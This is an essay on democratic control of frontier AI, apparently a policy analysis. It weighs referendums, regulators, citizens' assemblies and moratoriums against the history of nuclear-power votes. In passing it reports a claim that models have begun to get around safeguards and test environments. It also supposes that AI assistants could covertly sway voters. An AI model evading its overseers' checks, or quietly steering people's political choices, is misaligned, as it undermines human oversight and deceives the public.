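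The US federal government's role is harder to describe. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The White House finalized the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. A voluntary test can work like a licence if no company dares to skip it, but voters cannot judge the safety standard while the framework is unpublished.

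A company that wants to run a reactor has to convince a regulator first. An American AI developer writes its own safety standard, judges whether its model meets it, and decides whether to release the model. Governments can punish some broken promises afterwards, but the published laws don't require the developer to get anyone else's approval of the risk before release.

### Votes, consultations and polls so far

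The best-known demand for public consent is a statement on superintelligence launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) contains the full text. Signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

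Like Taiwan's conditional question of 2025, the demand combines an expert finding with public agreement. But the signatories did not specify who would determine that scientists agree, or whether public buy-in means a referendum, an act of parliament or a series of favourable polls. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators had proposed bans in the United States and Britain by September 2026. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the government to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

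California came closest to a popular vote on frontier AI itself. Citizens there can put laws on the ballot, though until recently they had rarely done so on technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By December 2025, campaigners had filed five AI initiatives (Ballotpedia News, 2025). One, by Alexander Oldham, would have created a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed experts. Developers of advanced AI would have submitted safety plans to the commission and notified it before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have limited an expansion if the plan was inadequate (official summary in California Secretary of State, *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation*, 2026). It would also have issued capability licences (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*).

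Oldham's proposal would have asked voters to approve something like a nuclear regulator for AI. It needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot and then a simple majority to pass. Oldham could start collecting signatures on 4 February 2026 but withdrew the initiative on 26 February.

Two other Californian initiatives, from OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, dealt with chatbots and children. In January 2026 the two organisations combined them into one measure with age checks, limits on emotional manipulation and independent safety audits, according to Common Sense Media (2026). None of the versions let voters decide whether anyone should build more capable models. Yet both original texts had a clause to cancel other AI safety measures on the same ballot, so a vote about children's chatbots could have cancelled a measure on catastrophic risk.

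Swiss voters may decide on a national measure that covers AI companies. The Internet-Initiative's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026), a proposed constitutional article, would oblige online platforms, search engines and providers of AI-generated content to protect people's basic rights and limit the manipulation of democratic decisions. Its committee has until 3 September 2027 to collect 100,000 signatures, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. The proposal concerns what AI systems produce for the public, so it would not require developers to get permission to train them.

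Local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, have been much more common. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local measures Americans decided on 3 November 2026. Voters rejected 13 pro-data-centre measures and approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity, 50 acres of land or 500,000 gallons of water a day will now need its own popular vote. Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

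These results are poor evidence of what people think about the risks of AI models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' concerns as water, electricity, land and noise. Those problems affect people living near a data centre, whereas a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer trains it in the next county. The 40 wins also make local opposition look more common than it is, because places where people already objected were more likely to hold a vote. Opposition does extend beyond those places, though. In a poll Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

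AI companies have run their own consultations, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reviews:

- In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow, and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week.
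- OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never grew into anything that matched the company's reach.
- Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022 about bullying in virtual reality, and two smaller ones about generative AI in 2023 and 2024.

The participants gave opinions on how AI should behave, but they did not decide whether a company could train or release a model. In January 2026, Anthropic published new principles for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with a few outside experts.

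Polls suggest that a referendum on superintelligence would start with a majority against it in the United States. In a Future of Life Institute survey, 64 percent thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 over half of American voters opposed companies building it. The institute's survey also found that 5 percent favoured the present lack of regulation. This doesn't support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the other 95 percent include people who were unsure, and may include some who want a fast race with rules.

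A 64 percent majority in a poll could also disappear during a campaign, as a similar majority for reactor closing dates did in Switzerland in 2016. Opponents of an AI ban could argue that China would build superintelligence instead, which is similar to the argument about German coal power.

### The argument for a vote

The argument for a public vote begins with who bears the risk. If a model helped someone release a new virus, it would endanger people who had no part in the developer's decision. One objection is that laboratories already do dangerous research on viruses without a referendum, and that outsiders also benefit if AI finds a new medicine. Exposure to a risk, then, does not always justify a vote. But the objection does not refute the claim that people should have some say over a danger to their lives. That claim becomes stronger as the worst possible outcome gets worse, and most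 decisions about medicines or factories cannot kill millions of people.

The argument for a public vote also assumes that experts cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. If testers found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 3 of 1,000 attempts, they still wouldn't know whether to accept that danger in exchange for faster medical research. The usual objection is that voters cannot decide this either unless they know how likely a disaster is, and AI experts' estimates of that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, a technical subject, many voters relied on their party.

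Supporters of a vote can answer that experts should estimate the risk and voters should choose the limit. Taiwan's conditional question only partly did this, because it didn't include a limit. A better ballot would include one, which requires an agreed way to measure the risk.

Supporters also argue that consent makes a dangerous decision legitimate. Critics can point out that, as with reactors, a majority cannot consent for the people it outvotes, or for foreigners and future generations. Supporters can reply that every democratic law binds people who opposed it, and that most of them accept the result because they had a fair chance to win. Landemore answers a similar objection about unequal participation by noting that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a good argument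 for starting with an imperfect procedure if its results can be corrected, but it does not apply to a disaster that kills the people the procedure excluded, because no later correction could help them.

Even if all the premises are true, they support public control in general, and a referendum is only one form of it. Elected parliaments also represent people at risk, set limits and give consent. Supporters of a referendum therefore have to show that a direct vote does these things better.

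### Regulators answerable to parliament, and citizens' assemblies

A regulator can read confidential test results, including details that would help an attacker. It can act within days and reverse a mistake without another referendum campaign. Parliament can tell the regulator how much risk to allow, and voters can replace the parliament. Sweden did something close to this in 1981 with its limit on radioactive releases. A minister whom voters could remove decided what was acceptable, and engineers then worked out how to achieve it.

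Elections are a blunt way to control such decisions, though. A voter who dislikes only the government's AI policy has to weigh it against taxes, schools and other issues, and has no useful choice if all parties agree, as the Swedish parties did on nuclear power in 1970. A regulator may also be too close to the industry, as in Italy in 1987, when the nuclear regulator was part of the agency that promoted nuclear power. A referendum at least lets voters judge AI policy separately from other issues, and the prospect of one gives parliament a reason to explain its policy.

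The case for citizens' assemblies is that they combine public judgment with time to learn. Organisers choose members by lot, pay experts to inform them and give them weeks or months to discuss a question before making recommendations. The head of OpenAI and one of its best-known critics both asked Congress for an AI agency like the one that approves drugs. Landemore, Sorota and Tang then proposed involving citizens' assemblies in governing AI, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023).

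*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides an assembly's possible work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to judging what society values and how much risk it should bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly suited to finding out why a model malfunctioned, which requires speed, special knowledge and sometimes secrecy. They also cannot manage an emergency, but they could decide in advance what officials may do in one. This division seems right, and it solves much of the problem of voters' knowledge, since members would need to understand the risk estimate but not produce it.

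An assembly of randomly chosen citizens has a weaker claim to speak for the whole public than a referendum does. If a country is split 52 to 48 on a question, a random group of 151 citizens will have a majority for the less popular side about 31 percent of the time, even before discussion changes anyone's mind. The organisers also choose the experts. Austria's government found in 1977 that balanced panels of scientists could not win the trust of an audience that thought the decision had already been made. One solution is to let an assembly draft the proposal and the whole electorate vote on it. Landemore's plan ends in a similar way. AI systems would first collect the views of a large part of the world's population, and online discussions would follow. The last stage would consist of national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly.

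In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think that a global assembly could also help rivals slow down together. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. Suppose a slower pace is worth 4 to each of two countries if both keep to it. A country that races while the other holds back gets 3, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* expects 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above two thirds. Independent inspections, reported to an assembly that both sides trust, could raise *q* above that level.

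The argument depends on governments valuing a win in the race alone at 3. If a government values it at 5, racing is better for it whatever the other country does, and no assembly can reassure anyone. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown, but a government that doubts the danger will not agree. The idea is also untested so far. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes the global assembly then being set up, whose first subject was climate.

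### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Nuclear referendums have taken months to hold, which hardly matters for a plant that takes ten years to plan and build. Austrians voted 130 days after parliament called their referendum, Taiwanese voters had 95 days in 2025, and the Swiss will vote in February 2027 on a law that parliament passed the previous June. But the leading AI developers release new models within weeks of one another, so a model could be out of date before the country had voted on it.

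A reactor also stays in one place, so its staff can shut it down if voters or inspectors withdraw their consent. A developer can similarly switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone may have a copy, and no vote can recall those copies.

A national electorate can at most bind developers in its own country and the sale of AI within its borders. Refusing to buy a foreign model offers no protection if the danger is a virus or an uncontrolled system. An equally serious problem is that a vote in the United States would leave out nearly everyone whom an American model could harm, since Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Even California's rules have effects abroad, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The people of Vorarlberg also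 had no vote on a Swiss reactor, but they at least lived near it and could demonstrate at the border.

AI also has no agreed counterpart to core damage frequency. Engineers calculate that figure from the recorded failures of parts such as pumps and diesel generators. A model's abilities emerge in training rather than being assembled from known parts, and developers discover many of them by testing. Some of the danger comes from people who will look for ways around safeguards, so past failure rates are a poor guide. Testers can count how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but no accepted method converts that count into a yearly chance of disaster. A ballot that offered voters a limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore mean little, because two honest regulators could estimate the same model's risk very differently.

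The most awkward difference is timing. The finished plant at Zwentendorf was harmless as long as nobody started the chain reaction, so Austrians could inspect it, debate it and refuse it. A model may be dangerous before its release, while its developer is testing it or using it for research. California's law addresses this risk by requiring large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Landemore and Tang, models have already begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. A vote on release may therefore come too late to prevent the danger, but a vote before training would have to be held without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

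### AI in the campaign

AI could also influence a referendum on frontier AI. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman writes that political groups already use AI to draft initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Its effect on the result would depend on how many people it reaches and how much it changes their views.

If one voter in ten discussed the ballot with a chatbot that openly argued for one side, and these conversations raised that side's share of their votes by 20 percentage points, its national share would rise by 2 points. That would have been enough to reverse the Austrian result of 1978 and the Swiss popular majority of February 1979. The 20 points are an assumption, and the effect in a real campaign could be much smaller, because both sides can use chatbots, many people would not want to talk to one, and people who change their minds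 during a conversation may change them back before polling day.

An AI assistant that people use for other purposes could also favour one side without telling them. A one-point shift across the electorate would have been enough to change the outcome in Austria. The assistants belong to companies whose future would depend on the vote. Swiss electricity companies could pay for advertisements against reactor closing dates, but they did not answer voters' private questions. Even an honest assistant would cause a problem for the jury theorem, because millions of voters who consulted the same few models could all make the same mistake.

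A country that held a referendum on frontier AI could require campaign chatbots to identify their sponsors and let independent researchers test how ordinary assistants answer questions about the ballot. These rules would be easier to enforce against large companies than against anonymous groups running their own models.

### Four ways to hold a vote

The main choice is what to put on the ballot. The table compares four designs with the nuclear votes that most resemble them.

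| Design | Closest nuclear case | What voters would judge | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each model | Austria 1978 | One model, before training or after tests | Too many votes, each too early or too late |
| Vote on the governing law | Switzerland, May 1979 | Risk limits and who applies them | Voters may misunderstand a long law, which may soon be out of date |
| Citizen-triggered veto | Swiss general licence | A regulator's decision, if enough people object | Long delays, or a veto after the model is in use |
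| Moratorium with an end date | Switzerland 1990 | A pause in training the largest models | Foreign developers continue |

A hypothetical training run shows how such votes would work. A company plans to train a model for 90 days. It would use the model internally from day 90, finish safety tests on day 120 and release it on day 180. A regulator estimates that the chance of the model causing a disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Other companies in the country are planning similar models, 20 a year in all.

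If parliament calls a vote on this model 30 days before training starts and allows the 95 days that Taiwan did, the country votes on day 65. The model isn't finished by then, so there are no test results to report. If parliament waits for the tests, the vote is on day 215, after the company has used the model internally for 125 days. Parliament could forbid internal use until the vote, but the company would then own an expensive model that it could not use, and its supporters would argue, as Zwentendorf's did, that so much money must not go to waste.

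Voters would also face 20 such questions a year. Many Swiss voters could not describe one of the nuclear initiatives of May 2003, when they had nine proposals to decide. Separate votes would hide the total risk as well. If each of the 20 models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^20 ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 percent a year.

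Voting on every model is the least workable of the four designs. Someone could reasonably accept the risk from each model but reject the total risk, which would never be on the ballot.

In a vote on the law, the electorate approves the rules before the company starts, and a regulator applies them to each model. Suppose the law limits the risk to 1 in 1,000 per model, and the regulator's estimate for one model ranges from well below that limit to well above it. Whether the company can proceed then depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator refuses if the company has to show that the whole range is below the limit, but the company goes ahead if the regulator has to show that the whole range is above it.

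Ordinary voters can understand and debate a burden of proof without knowing how a model works. They could also vote on a combined limit for all models, and on whether the regulator must approve training and internal use as well as release. A vote on the law is therefore the best fit for a technology that changes quickly. Its weakness is that voters may misunderstand what they are approving, as did most of the Swiss who voted for the revised Atomic Energy Act in May 1979. An expiry date would help, because parliament would have to explain the law again and correct the parts that no longer worked.

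Under a citizen-triggered veto, the regulator permits the model on day 120, and opponents may then collect signatures against the decision. The Swiss constitution allows 100 days for an optional referendum, so they would have until day 220. The next Swiss nuclear vote will take place 145 days after opponents handed in their signatures. At the same pace, if opponents of the model submit theirs on day 220, the country votes on day 365.

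If the permit is suspended until then, every model waits at least 100 days even when nobody objects, and a disputed one waits more than eight months. If the permit takes effect at once, the company could release the model on day 180 and sell it for six months before the vote. A No vote could still stop a model running on the company's own computers, but it could not recall published weights. AI may also make signatures much cheaper to collect, so a number that once indicated serious opposition might be reached by anyone with enough money. A veto would make more sense for rare decisions, such as allowing a new class of more dangerous systems, than for every model that a regulator approves.

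Voters could pass a moratorium that bans training runs above a certain size for two years, including the proposed run. They could support it because they think the country needs more time, even without test results or a precise estimate of the risk. The Swiss moratorium of 1990 won because it attracted people who distrusted new reactors but did not want to close the old ones. An AI moratorium could similarly appeal to people who want to keep today's models but fear stronger ones.

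The Swiss moratorium disrupted little, since the backers of the Kaiseraugst plant had already given up and nobody was about to build another. An AI moratorium would interrupt projects in progress while foreign competitors continued with theirs. It would also be hard to define. For example, a law that bans training runs above 50 units of computing power would block a model that needs 100. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the company could train the same model with 25 units after two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Someone would have to lower the limit during the moratorium, and voters should know in advance who would do that.

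A moratorium's end date determines what happens if politicians cannot agree. When a two-year moratorium expires, training may resume even if nobody has made it safer. The 2025 superintelligence statement has no end date, so its ban would continue until both scientists and the public were satisfied. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, therefore describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not as a moratorium "in the usual sense". The statement would require people who want to build superintelligence to make their case, whereas a fixed end date would require supporters of the ban to win again.
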